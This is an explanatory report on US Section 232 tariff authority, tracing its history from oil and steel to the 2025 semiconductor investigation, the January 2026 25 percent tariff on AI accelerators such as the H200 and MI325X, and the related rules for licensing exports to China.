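# Section 232 tariffs on semiconductors and AI hardware

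## What Section 232 allows, and how it was used before 2025

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President restrict imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. For decades presidents used it mainly against foreign oil, and from 2018 against steel and aluminum. In April 2025, Commerce opened a Section 232 investigation of semiconductors, the machines that make them, and products that contain them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In January 2026, President Trump put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow range of AI chips.

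Those chips are AI accelerators, which are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia and AMD are American companies that design their own chips but pay other firms to make them, mostly the Taiwanese company TSMC at its plants in Taiwan. So the accelerators in American data centers are usually imported.

### Tariffs and export controls

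A tariff is a tax on goods entering a country. The importer pays it at the border, usually as a percentage of the goods' value (an ad valorem duty), and anyone who pays can bring the goods in. An export control bars sellers from sending certain goods or technology abroad without a license, which the government can refuse to grant.

The Constitution gives Congress power over import tariffs but forbids taxes on exports, according to *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, which does legal and policy research for Congress. The federal government can therefore block a chip's export but cannot tax it.

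The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the import cases listed on its *Section 232 Investigations* page. It also licenses controlled exports and writes the rules for them. In January 2025, for example, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks on sales of advanced chips.

Two other tariff laws come up alongside Section 232. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative, the President's chief trade negotiator, to impose tariffs in response to a foreign country's unfair trade practices. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the President economic powers in a declared emergency. Trump based the broad country tariffs of 2025 on IEEPA, but the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that it does not authorize tariffs. The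 Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) summarizes the ruling. Section 232 is on firmer legal ground than IEEPA but slower to use. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, called the remaining tariff laws less flexible than IEEPA had been, because they require fact-finding or procedural steps, or cap the tariffs.

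### The procedure

Section 232 is codified at section 1862 of the U.S. Code's *Title 19*. The Secretary of Commerce can open an investigation at the request of the head of any federal department or agency, on an application from an "interested party" such as a manufacturer, or unprompted. The Secretary must notify the Secretary of Defense immediately and consult the Pentagon on method and policy. Public hearings are optional. The regulations in *Section 232 Investigations* (2001), a guide BIS published under its former name, the Bureau of Export Administration, bar cross-examination of witnesses at hearings and let the Commerce Department skip its usual evidence-gathering steps in an emergency.

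Commerce then has 270 days to report to the President on whether the goods are arriving "in such quantities or under such circumstances" that they "threaten to impair the national security". Congress never defined national security, but subsection (d) lists what the Secretary and the President must weigh: the domestic production that defense will need, the capacity of US industry to supply it, the available workers and materials, and the investment the industry needs to grow.

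The same subsection requires both officials to look well beyond defense. They must recognize "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation" to its security, and consider unemployment, lost government revenue, and lost skills or investment where imports displace American products. They may consider other factors too. A Secretary can therefore find a threat in the decline of an industry even if the armed forces have all the supplies they need.

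The case ends if the Secretary finds no threat. Otherwise, the President has 90 days to decide whether to agree and, if so, what to do and for how long. The President must put the action into effect within 15 days of that decision and send Congress written reasons within 30. A case can therefore take up to 375 days from opening to tariff. The President does not have to follow Commerce's recommendation, and the law does not cap a tariff's rate or duration.

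The President can also negotiate an agreement that limits the imports. If the talks produce no agreement within 180 days, or the agreement does not work, the law directs the President to take whatever other action he thinks necessary or publish his reasons for taking none. It sets no deadline for this second step. Trump sent the dispute over imported cars to negotiation in May 2019, then imposed a 25 percent tariff on them in March 2025 based on the same investigation. The Congressional Research Service notes that a President could keep a case suspended this way for years. In October 2026 Trump chose negotiation over tariffs for wind turbines and for robotics and industrial machinery, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Section 232 Investigations* page.

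Congress kept little control over Section 232 actions. Since 1980 it has had a special procedure for cancelling them by joint resolution, but the procedure covers only petroleum, and the President can veto the resolution. Commerce must publish the unclassified parts of its report, but the law sets no deadline. In December 2019 Congress passed a statute ordering the release of the car report within 30 days, but the report came out in 2021, under the next administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026).

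### Oil, machine tools and chip packages

Between 1962 and 1995 the government carried out 24 investigations or related actions under Section 232, by the Congressional Research Service's count. It found a threat in eight of them, seven about petroleum and one about machine tools. Presidents responded to the oil findings with import fees and with embargoes on Iran in 1979 and Libya in 1982.

A challenge to one of those fees led to the ruling on which every later Section 232 tariff depends. In January 1975, after the Treasury (which then ran the investigations) found that oil imports threatened national security, President Ford raised the license fees that oil importers paid. The challengers argued that the power to "adjust the imports" covered only limits on quantity, such as quotas. In *FEA v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976), Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the Supreme Court that the law's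 text and legislative history also allowed "monetary exactions", which include license fees and duties.

The Court also rejected the argument that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. Under a rule from 1928, Congress may delegate tariff decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Court concluded that Section 232 met this test because the President can act only after an agency has found a threat.

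In June 1980 Congress passed a law ending the oil import fee that President Carter had proclaimed in April. The fee proved illegal, according to the Bureau of Export Administration guide.

In 1986, President Reagan put off a formal decision in the machine tools case and asked foreign suppliers to limit their exports. Japan and Taiwan agreed to do so for five years from January 1987. World Trade Organization rules now prohibit such arrangements.

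The first Section 232 petition involving semiconductors came in November 1992, when two American firms, Coors Electronic Package Company and Ceramic Process Systems, sought relief from imports of ceramic packages. A package is the housing that protects a chip and connects it to a circuit board. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Effect of Imports of Ceramic Semiconductor Packages on the National Security* (1993), virtually every US military system relied on ceramic packages, and defense products accounted for about 20 percent of American use. The investigators found that the domestic industry's profits, capacity, investment and employment had all fallen between 1990 and 1992. Even so, Commerce announced in August 1993 that the imports posed no present threat.

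The Los Angeles Times' *White House Rejects Protection for U.S. Makers of Key Chip Parts* (1993), however, describes a dispute between the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. Japanese companies supplied nearly 90 percent of the packages the Pentagon used, and one of them, Kyocera, held roughly 70 percent of the world market. Commerce staff, backed by Secretary Ron Brown, wanted to declare a threat and have the Pentagon favor American suppliers, but senior Pentagon officials pressed them to drop the plan. Much of this comes from unnamed officials, but Kenneth Flamm, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, gave the Pentagon's position on the record, saying that American factories, especially IBM's, had spare capacity they could bring into use quickly in a war.

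The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that Commerce recommended a manufacturing center under the Navy, research programs at national laboratories and a joint working group with industry instead of tariffs. By December 1993 the White House had deferred these measures and begun a further study. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's guide, a joint Defense and Commerce plan eventually led to a low-cost packaging initiative. The Department of Commerce's *Section 232 Investigations* fact sheet lists research funding from the Pentagon as the remedy.

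The petitioners argued that every advanced weapon needed a part that came almost entirely from one foreign country, much as people now argue about chips from Taiwan. The argument failed in 1993 largely because the military was content with its suppliers.

### The steel and aluminum tariffs of 2018

By 2017 Section 232 had almost fallen out of use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Investigations* (2019), 26 investigations before Trump first took office had led to nine findings of a threat to national security and six trade actions, the last of which was arguably the 1986 machine tools agreements. Trump's first administration completed seven investigations and found a threat in six.

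The steel and aluminum cases relied on the economic half of subsection (d). The Secretary found that the imports threatened security by "weakening" the internal economy, in the Congressional Research Service's words. According to the steel industry and other experts, excess capacity abroad, mainly in China, had been depressing world prices. The Secretary also set a target for the share of American steelmaking capacity in use, and that target later mattered in court.

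From March 23, 2018, importers paid 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum. Brazil and South Korea soon accepted quotas on steel in exchange for exemption from the steel tariff, Argentina accepted quotas on both metals in exchange for exemption from both tariffs, and Australia was exempted without quotas. That August, Trump doubled the rate on Turkish steel to 50 percent.

American companies could also ask Commerce to exclude particular products from the tariffs. By April 2019 they had filed nearly 70,000 requests for steel. Commerce had granted over 16,000 and denied about 46,000, an approval rate of roughly one in four among decided requests. Of about 10,000 requests for aluminum, it had granted 3,000 and denied 500. Several members of Congress complained about how the process worked.

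In 2019, the Congressional Research Service expected the metal tariffs to help some metal producers, who would gain from higher prices and expand output, but to raise costs for carmakers, builders and other users of metal. A chip tariff raises the same problem, since far more companies buy accelerators than could make them in the United States. Trading partners responded to the metal tariffs by retaliating against American goods and bringing cases at the World Trade Organization. The US government responded that the organization's exception for "essential security interests" covered the tariffs.

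Trump also threatened Section 232 tariffs on other goods as negotiating leverage, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Investigations* (2021) noted. The Biden administration largely kept the steel and aluminum tariffs, though it replaced some with quotas. In 2025 Trump ended the exclusion process and raised both rates to 50 percent. As of September 2026, tariffs still applied to steel and aluminum from nearly all trading partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026).

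### How far the courts have let the power stretch

Importers challenged the metal tariffs in the Court of International Trade, which hears such cases first, and on appeal in the Federal Circuit, but they mostly lost. The Federal Circuit had decided in 1985 that it would overturn a President's tariff action only for "a clear misconstruction of the governing statute", a significant procedural violation or action outside the delegated authority. It does not review the President's motives or findings of fact.

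The American Institute for International Steel, a trade association, argued that Section 232 gives the President power that belongs to Congress. In 2019 the trade court held that *Algonquin* required it to reject the claim, but remarked that the statute leaves "very few tools beyond his reach". Judge Gary Katzmann wrote separately of the President's "virtually unbridled discretion" and asked what would count as excessive delegation if Section 232 did not. The Federal Circuit affirmed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

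An importer of Turkish steel sought a partial refund, arguing that Trump had doubled the tariff after the deadlines for acting had passed. The trade court agreed that the deadlines bind the President, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Circuit Examines the Scope of Presidential Tariff Authority*. The Federal Circuit reversed in *Transpacific Steel LLC v. US* (2021). It reasoned that the first proclamation, issued on time, had announced "a continuing course of action" that could include later adjustments. The increase came soon afterwards and served the same capacity target as the original finding. Judge Jimmie Reyna dissented, arguing that the plain text bars new action after the deadlines and that courts should take care not to enlarge a power that belongs to Congress.

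*PrimeSource* (2023) concerned derivative products, meaning goods that contain or are made from the article under investigation. In 2020 Trump had extended the metal tariffs to some derivatives that Commerce had not investigated, including steel nails and staples. The statute covers imports of "the article and its derivatives", and the Federal Circuit upheld the extension, holding that the President may adjust imports of derivatives whether or not the Secretary has reported on them. This power is very broad for chips, since their derivatives could include servers, phones and cars.

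In a third appeal, *USP Holdings* (2022), the court held that the threat need not be imminent and that a tariff need not have an end date. It also refused to consider whether substantial evidence supported the Secretary's finding, which is the usual test for a federal agency's factual conclusions.

The President still cannot act unless the Secretary finds a threat. The *Transpacific* court also limited its ruling to the facts of the case, and did not address "other circumstances" in which a President changes an action without a new report (quoted in S&P Global, 2021). In *PrimeSource*, the court repeated that a stale finding might raise a different question. A President who relied on an old report for a new purpose would have a weaker legal case than Trump had in 2018.

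The deferential standard of review may not last either. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and litigants have argued that the Federal Circuit's 1985 rule should be abandoned too. That change alone might make little difference. When importers of solar panels raised the point under a different tariff law, the Federal Circuit read the statute without deference and still ruled for the President. A stricter limit on Congress's power to delegate would be a bigger threat to Section 232. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2024 that at least five justices had expressed interest in reconsidering the Court's approach to delegation, which it applied in *Algonquin*.

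## The semiconductor investigation of April to December 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opened the semiconductor investigation on April 1, 2025. On April 16, his department asked for public comments by May 7 in a Federal Register notice, *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Section 232 National Security Investigation*. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) wrote that month that it would be surprised if the investigation did not lead to tariffs or some other restriction. It also noted that Lutnick had talked during his confirmation about using tariffs to support export controls.

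### The scope of the investigation

The investigation covered leading-edge chips, including AI accelerators, and legacy chips, which are older designs still used in cars, appliances and weapons. It also covered bare wafers (the thin silicon discs on which manufacturers build chips), chipmaking equipment and its components, and derivative products, including any downstream product that contains a chip.

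A tariff on chips alone would not apply to an imported $1,000 laptop containing $200 worth of chips, because the chips arrive inside a finished computer. If the President also taxed derivative products such as the laptop, the importer would probably pay on the value of the chips inside, according to Mondaq's *Who Is Stacking the Chips*, which bases this on the tariffs on steel and aluminum derivatives. At 25 percent, the tariff would be $50, compared with $250 if it applied to the whole laptop.

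If the tariff left out derivatives, a factory in Texas that imported chips to build laptops would pay it, while a competitor in Vietnam that shipped finished laptops would not. But covering derivatives means working out what chips are in each product, what they cost and where they came from. The think tank CSIS warned in *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* that applying tariffs to everything with a semiconductor inside would be "a logistical nightmare".

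Commerce asked how much of American demand domestic factories could meet for each type of chip, how heavily imports depended on a few foreign plants, and whether foreign governments could cut off supplies. It also asked about foreign subsidies, machines that only foreign companies make, and whether tariffs or quotas were necessary.

### What companies and governments told Commerce

Commerce received 207 comments. Shepard (2025), in *Trump’s chip tariff threat sparks pushback from auto industry to tech*, described a Bloomberg review of 154 of them. Most commenters supported making more chips in the United States, but most also worried about tariffs and wanted any tariff to be narrow. Tesla, General Motors, Ford, Taiwan and China all had reservations.

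TSMC's Arizona subsidiary told Commerce that tariffs could reduce demand for its American customers' products and delay its $165 billion investment in the state. It wanted the administration to exempt companies that had already committed to building chip factories in the United States, according to eeNews Europe's *TSMC gets tough, warns US over chip import tariffs*. The exemption would have given TSMC an advantage over competitors without American plants. TrendForce's *Giants Split on Chip Tariffs* (2025) reported that TSMC also opposed tariffs on finished products and wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories.

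Intel, which makes many of its own chips, wanted exemptions for American-made wafers and for chips made abroad with American technology. Micron, the only large American maker of memory chips, asked for a temporary exemption for chipmaking equipment, replacement parts, construction materials and chemicals, as Clarke reported in *Intel, Micron, Qualcomm, TI join call for chip tariff exemptions*. Qualcomm, which designs chips but has other companies make them, argued that it and its American customers rely on imports.

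The public learned less from the equipment makers. ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, marked its filing confidential. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, also filed comments, and its trade principles include reducing and eliminating tariffs.

Chip buyers wrote mostly about cost and parts they could not get in the United States. The National Marine Manufacturers Association said many boat components have no American equivalent. Tesla warned that tariffs on inputs in short domestic supply would strain resources during the "global artificial intelligence race". BSA (2025), which represents software companies, asked Commerce to exclude imported inputs that the President's policies required. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, recommended a narrower investigation.

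South Korea argued that its trade in chips and equipment with the United States was balanced and that its products posed no significant risk to American security, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Submits Opinion to U.S*. Japan argued that no country could locate the whole chip supply chain within its borders, and Taiwan asked the United States to exclude its chips. China and the European Union accused the United States of using national security as cover for protectionism, as the Korea Economic Daily's *South Korea, Japan, and Taiwan Request US to Refrain from Semiconductor Tariffs* reported.

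Commenters opposed the tariffs by a wide margin, but this is weak evidence about whether tariffs are a good idea. Most of the opponents expected to pay the tariffs or lose sales because of them, while people who would benefit from a more secure chip supply in ten years had little reason to comment.

### The rates Trump floated

While Commerce investigated, Trump publicly suggested several tariff rates. By May 2025 he had mentioned 25, 50 or 100 percent. In August he promised a tariff of about 100 percent on foreign-made chips, with an exemption for companies building in the United States. Focus Taiwan reported that a Japanese representative in Taipei warned that high chip tariffs would hinder Japan's efforts to make its supply chains more resilient. Later in August Trump said the rate could reach 300 percent, according to CGTN's *Tariffs disrupt semiconductor supply chain* (2025).

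None of these rates took effect in 2025, but the idea of sparing companies that invest in American production reappeared in Commerce's recommendations.

### The December findings

Lutnick sent his report to the President on December 22, 2025, the 265th of the 270 days the law allows. Commerce had not released the report by January 20, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026). Trump's proclamation of January 14, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), made the findings public. It summarizes Commerce's conclusions but gives little of the evidence for them.

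The Secretary found that imports of chips, chipmaking equipment and derivative products threaten national security. Radar, missile guidance and electronic warfare depend on chips, as do all 16 sectors that the government classifies as critical infrastructure. The United States uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips but "fully manufactures" only about 10 percent of those it needs. The Secretary also found that the country could not make enough of certain chipmaking tools, such as advanced lithography and etching machines.

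The word "fully" presumably excludes from the 10 percent any chip that is fabricated in Arizona but packaged in Asia. Companies often split production between countries in this way. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments Section 232 Investigation* (2025) noted that American chip companies have about two-thirds of their fabrication plants in the United States, which is compatible with the 10 percent figure. The proclamation does not specify whether the 10 percent is a share of the number of chips or of their value.

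The Secretary found that imports of AI chips are a threat when the importation "does not contribute to the buildout of the United States technology supply chain". The threat therefore depends on what the buyer does with the chip. An accelerator bound for an American data center might be harmless, while an identical one in transit to another country might not be. This reading has some basis in the text of Section 232, which refers to the "circumstances" of imports as well as their quantity. But it is very different from the steel case, in which the imports were a threat because they displaced American production.

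### The case for broad chip tariffs

The case for a broad tariff holds only if dependence on foreign chips is dangerous, a tariff would move production to the United States, and the gain would be worth the cost.

Taiwan makes nearly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. A war or blockade there could cut off the supply of these chips to both American industry and the armed forces, and replacement factories would take years to build.

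The main objection is that supply from allies is not much of a threat. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in *Semiconductor Imports and U.S. National Security* (2025) that the danger comes particularly from China's growing role in the supply chain. It added that imports also help security, since competitive prices let the military buy more with its budget. There is a precedent in a 1983 case on nuts, bolts and large screws. According to Hughes Hubbard, the government saw no need in that case to restrict supplies from friendly countries located away from likely conflicts.

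Taiwan is a friendly supplier, but its location puts supply at risk. The Netherlands, which supplies the lithography machines, seems to be both friendly and safely located. The argument from dependence on imports is therefore strong for leading-edge chips from Taiwan but much weaker for a uniform tariff on all countries and products.

**Moving production.** A tariff raises the price of imported chips, so American factories can charge more and still find buyers. The Semiconductor Industry Association said that building and running a chip factory cost 30 to 50 percent more in the United States than in Asia, though tax breaks and other incentives had recently narrowed the gap. If chip prices differed by the same percentage, imports would still be cheaper than American chips after a 25 percent tariff, but more expensive after a 100 percent tariff.

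But a tariff protects American factories only in their home market. About 70 percent of the American chip industry's revenue comes from customers abroad, and other countries can retaliate. In April 2025 China decided to treat a chip as coming from wherever its wafer was fabricated. Chips made in the United States and packaged elsewhere therefore faced China's tariffs on American goods, which had risen to 125 percent. The association warned that this would encourage companies to build supply chains outside the United States.

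A broad tariff could also make the new factories more expensive. Intel told Commerce that equipment and machinery make up two-thirds of the cost of building one. The association estimated that each percentage point of duty on manufacturing inputs adds 0.64 percent to construction costs, so a 25 percent duty would add about 16 percent. This estimate may be too high, because it comes close to assuming that the duty applies to every machine, and American companies have almost half of the world equipment market. Still, one of ASML's most advanced machines can cost nearly $400 million, and a 25 percent tariff would add almost $100 million.

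Supporters of tariffs can reasonably reply that the equipment could be exempted, but a new factory can still take more than five years to build in the United States, and earning back the investment can take another five to ten. A company that broke ground in 2025 might not produce many chips until 2030, and until then its American customers would pay the tariff with no domestic supplier to switch to.

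The association proposed phasing in any tariff, or using a tariff rate quota, which charges a low rate up to a set quantity of imports and a higher rate above it. A tariff announced years ahead could in principle attract factories before anyone pays it. But investors would have to believe that it would survive several changes of policy, and under Section 232 a President can change or drop a tariff without asking Congress.

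The White House pointed to investments that companies had already announced, including TSMC's expansion in Arizona. It is hard to tell how much of this investment the threat of tariffs caused. The association counted more than $540 billion in investments announced by its members, but the count goes back to 2020, and the companies also had subsidies as an incentive.

Those subsidies came mainly from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which offered grants and a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories. A subsidy closes the cost gap directly without raising prices for American chip buyers, and it helps a factory compete for exports as well as domestic sales. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, the association and Boston Consulting Group projected that American chipmaking capacity would triple by 2032. Both the association and TSMC asked for a longer tax credit in their comments.

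Subsidies cost taxpayers money and, unlike tariffs, give chip buyers no particular reason to choose an American factory. The two can work together, and a tariff that exempts companies investing in the United States is itself a kind of subsidy.

*Short-Circuited* (Ezell, Long and Ostertag 2025), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, has the most detailed of these cost estimates. It estimates that a 25 percent tariff on all chip imports would lower American economic growth by 0.18 percent in the first year and 0.76 percent in the tenth.

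In ITIF's model, a tariff makes computers and other technology more expensive, so businesses buy less of it and end up with a smaller stock of equipment. ITIF assumed, based on earlier research, that a 1 percent smaller stock means 0.06 percent less GDP. Its GDP results therefore imply a stock about 3 percent smaller in the first year and nearly 13 percent smaller in the tenth. The slowdown would also reduce income and consumption tax revenue by more than the tariff raised, leaving the government with a net loss of over $165 billion by the tenth year, according to ITIF's *US Semiconductor Tariffs Could Reduce GDP Growth by $1.4 Trillion* (2025).

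These numbers are sensitive to how the model is set up. ITIF's updated paper, *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026), puts the cumulative loss from a 25 percent tariff at $4.4 trillion over ten years, about three times the 2025 headline figure. As ITIF describes it, the model estimates the cost of the tariff but puts no value on new factories or on protection against a cutoff of supply from Taiwan.

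AI companies would pay a large share of the tariffs' cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that chips can account for more than 60 percent of the cost of a data center. If all of those chips were subject to a 25 percent tariff and suppliers passed it on in full, the data center would cost about 15 percent more. The association also calculated that makers of products containing chips must raise their prices by $3 for every extra dollar they spend on chips to keep the same profit margins.

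The proclamation includes no estimate of what a long interruption of supply from Taiwan would cost, how likely it is, or how much a tariff would reduce the loss. Supporters may be right that such an interruption would cost far more than the tariffs, but without those estimates, the claim that the gain exceeds the cost remains a judgment. That claim is easier to defend for a tariff that exempts equipment and starts late than for an immediate one on everything that contains a chip.

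### The two-phase recommendation

Lutnick recommended a first phase in which the government would continue trade negotiations and immediately put a 25 percent tariff on "a very narrow category" of chips important to the administration's AI policies. Chips imported to help build up the American technology supply chain would be exempt.

In the second phase, after the negotiations had concluded, the United States would impose broader tariffs on semiconductors at a "significant" rate. A tariff offset program would reduce the tariffs for companies investing in American chip production or in certain parts of its supply chain.

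Negotiating first was close to what the Semiconductor Industry Association and CNAS had asked for, although both wanted an agreement among allies and the association regarded tariffs as a poor second choice. In January 2026 Trump ordered the negotiations and imposed the narrow tariff. He said only that he "may consider" significant tariffs in the second phase, depending on how the talks went. Those tariffs could cover chips, derivative products and chipmaking equipment, including the machines that Micron and Intel had asked him to exempt.

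## The January 2026 tariff on AI chips and the licenses to sell them to China

The narrow tariff of January 2026 began as an attempt to charge chip companies for access to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 there, a weakened accelerator designed to comply with earlier export controls. The administration reversed that decision in the summer, and on August 10 The New York Times (2025) reported that the government would take a cut of Nvidia's and AMD's AI chip sales in China. The agreed rate was 15 percent. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not issued a regulation requiring the payment.

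On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries if the U.S. government received 25 percent. Other American chipmakers could have the same terms, according to *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025). The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, as Entrepreneur's *U.S. Allows Nvidia To Ship H200 Chips To China* noted. It was unclear whether sales would follow, because Beijing had told Chinese companies not to use American technology, according to TechCentral's *China will get Nvidia H200 chips*.

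A Commerce Department rule and a presidential proclamation put the announcement into effect five weeks later. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15. Until then, BIS had normally refused applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China and Macau, a policy called presumption of denial. It now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions.

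Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on January 14, and its 25 percent tariff started the next day. The text in the Federal Register does not mention China, and neither document refers to the other, but together they produce the payment that Trump had announced.

### Which chips pay, and which can get a license

Both documents sort chips by two measurements. Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate, in gigabytes per second (GB/s), at which a chip exchanges data with its memory chips. Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing speed:

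TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the speed on a manufacturer's data sheet usually includes the factor of two. Multiplying that speed by the bit length gives the TPP. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

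Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The official definition of TPP excludes the shortcut, so the speed that counts is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832.

The tariff applies to chips in either of two bands:

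- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

The export rule sets only upper limits. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The table applies both tests to four chips, using the manufacturers' figures.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second (8-bit) | TPP | Bandwidth (GB/s) | 25 percent tariff | License policy for China |
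| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | Presumption of denial |

The bands fit closely around two products, the H200 and the MI325X, which the export rule also names as examples. The tariff does not cover the more powerful B200, or the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory. Nvidia could therefore apply to sell H100s to China without owing the 25 percent tariff.

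The tariff also covers servers and other products that contain one of these chips. It applies only to goods that customs classifies as computers, computer units or computer parts, so it excludes bare integrated circuits, which have a separate heading. This exclusion probably makes little difference to Nvidia, which sells the H200 mounted on modules and cards.

### The route from Taiwan to China

AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) summarizes a November 7, 2026 *New York Times* report that H200s assembled in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China, and that the U.S. government collects 25 percent of their value when they do. A direct flight from Taiwan would be far shorter, but the export rule makes it impractical.

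Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. If Nvidia asked to ship the same chip directly from Taiwan, BIS would apply the presumption of denial. An independent laboratory in the United States must also check every shipment before it leaves, but it can test a sample from each batch rather than every chip.

Nvidia or its supplier has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. Most American uses are exempt from the tariff, but chips bound for China are not, so the importer owes 25 percent. On a chip with an assumed customs value of $30,000, the duty would be $7,500. Companies that re-export goods can usually claim back most of their import duty, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

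A 25 percent tariff differs from a 25 percent share of sales because customs normally values goods at the price paid when they were sold for export to the United States. If Nvidia's American business buys finished modules from a contract manufacturer for much less than the Chinese customer pays, the duty could be well below 25 percent of the final price.

Companies can bring goods into a foreign trade zone and ship them abroad again without paying duty, because customs law treats these secure sites inside the United States as outside the country's customs territory. The proclamation requires covered chips to enter a zone under "privileged foreign status", which fixes their tariff treatment on arrival. The duty is still owed only if the chips later enter the American market.

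But the export rule requires laboratories to test the chips in "the customs territory of the United States", so a batch that stays entirely inside a zone cannot qualify. It is less clear whether a company could send out only the sample for testing and leave the other chips in the zone.

Bonded warehouses may be a bigger gap. They are inside the customs territory, and goods that leave one for another country normally owe no duty. The proclamation also preserves Chapter 98 of the tariff schedule, which allows some temporary duty-free imports for testing. It is uncertain whether customs would accept either route for chips that already have a Chinese buyer. A company that tried one would still need a license from the Commerce Department, which recommended the tariff.

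### The other license conditions

The export rule limits a company's exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the chip went on sale, measured in total processing performance (TPP). For a single model, this is half the number of units. The Center for a New American Security estimated that Nvidia may have sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would put the limit at about 1 million. The limit rises only if American customers keep buying H200s.

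The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, and that it will not divert factory capacity from chips of similar or higher quality for American users. The second condition is hard to check because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so a newly made H200 may well use capacity that could have gone to a Blackwell chip. The condition is easier to meet with chips from existing stock.

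The remaining conditions are meant to keep the chips from the Chinese military and other barred users:

- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons programs.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, and the exporter must describe the buyer's physical security.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, or with parent companies there.
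- If the buyer rents out computing power, it cannot pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to undisclosed users without permission.

Most of these depend on information from the Chinese buyer. BIS may check that information by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require inspections in China.

### Is it a tax on exports?

The Constitution bans taxes on "Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licenses, separately prohibits fees for submitting or processing a license application. The 15 percent revenue share of 2025 was especially vulnerable to challenge under the 2018 act, because the companies would have been paying in return for licenses. The 2026 arrangement replaces that payment with an import duty, which customs collects under a different law.

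The government's best defense is that the duty is owed when the chip enters the country, whatever happens to it afterwards. Someone who imported an H200 for an American use outside the exemptions would pay the same amount. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on cheese made for export because the tax applied to all cheese of that kind, not to exporting it. The government can also argue that testing in the United States serves a real purpose, since American officials can supervise a laboratory in California more easily than one in Taiwan.

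Challengers would reply that courts should look at how the duty works rather than what it is called. The government exempts most American uses, makes exporters to China bring their chips through the United States, and then refuses the usual refund when the chips leave. In his announcement, Trump described the payment as a condition of selling to China. The Supreme Court has also enforced the export clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a port charge on exports that the government had called a user fee, because the charge depended on the cargo's value rather than the services provided.

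That precedent does not settle the question, because the port charge applied to goods as exporters loaded them, while the chip duty comes due before the American leg of the journey to China begins. A court would also have to decide whether a Taiwanese-made chip that stops in the United States for testing is "exported from" a state. The constitutional claim is serious, but calling the charge an import duty gives the government a much better case than it would have had for a direct charge on exports. The claim about license fees looks weaker, since an applicant pays nothing to BIS and owes the duty whether or not BIS later grants the license.

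Nvidia and AMD are the obvious candidates to challenge the tariff in court, because importers can seek refunds of duties they have paid. But they need BIS to keep approving their licenses, and a victory might lead the administration to stop the sales to China.

Another objection is that the tariff does not serve the purpose of Section 232. Trump justified the tariff as a way to encourage American production and reduce reliance on imported chips. But an H200 bound for China does not make the United States more dependent on Taiwan, and it is imported only because the export rule requires it to pass through the United States.

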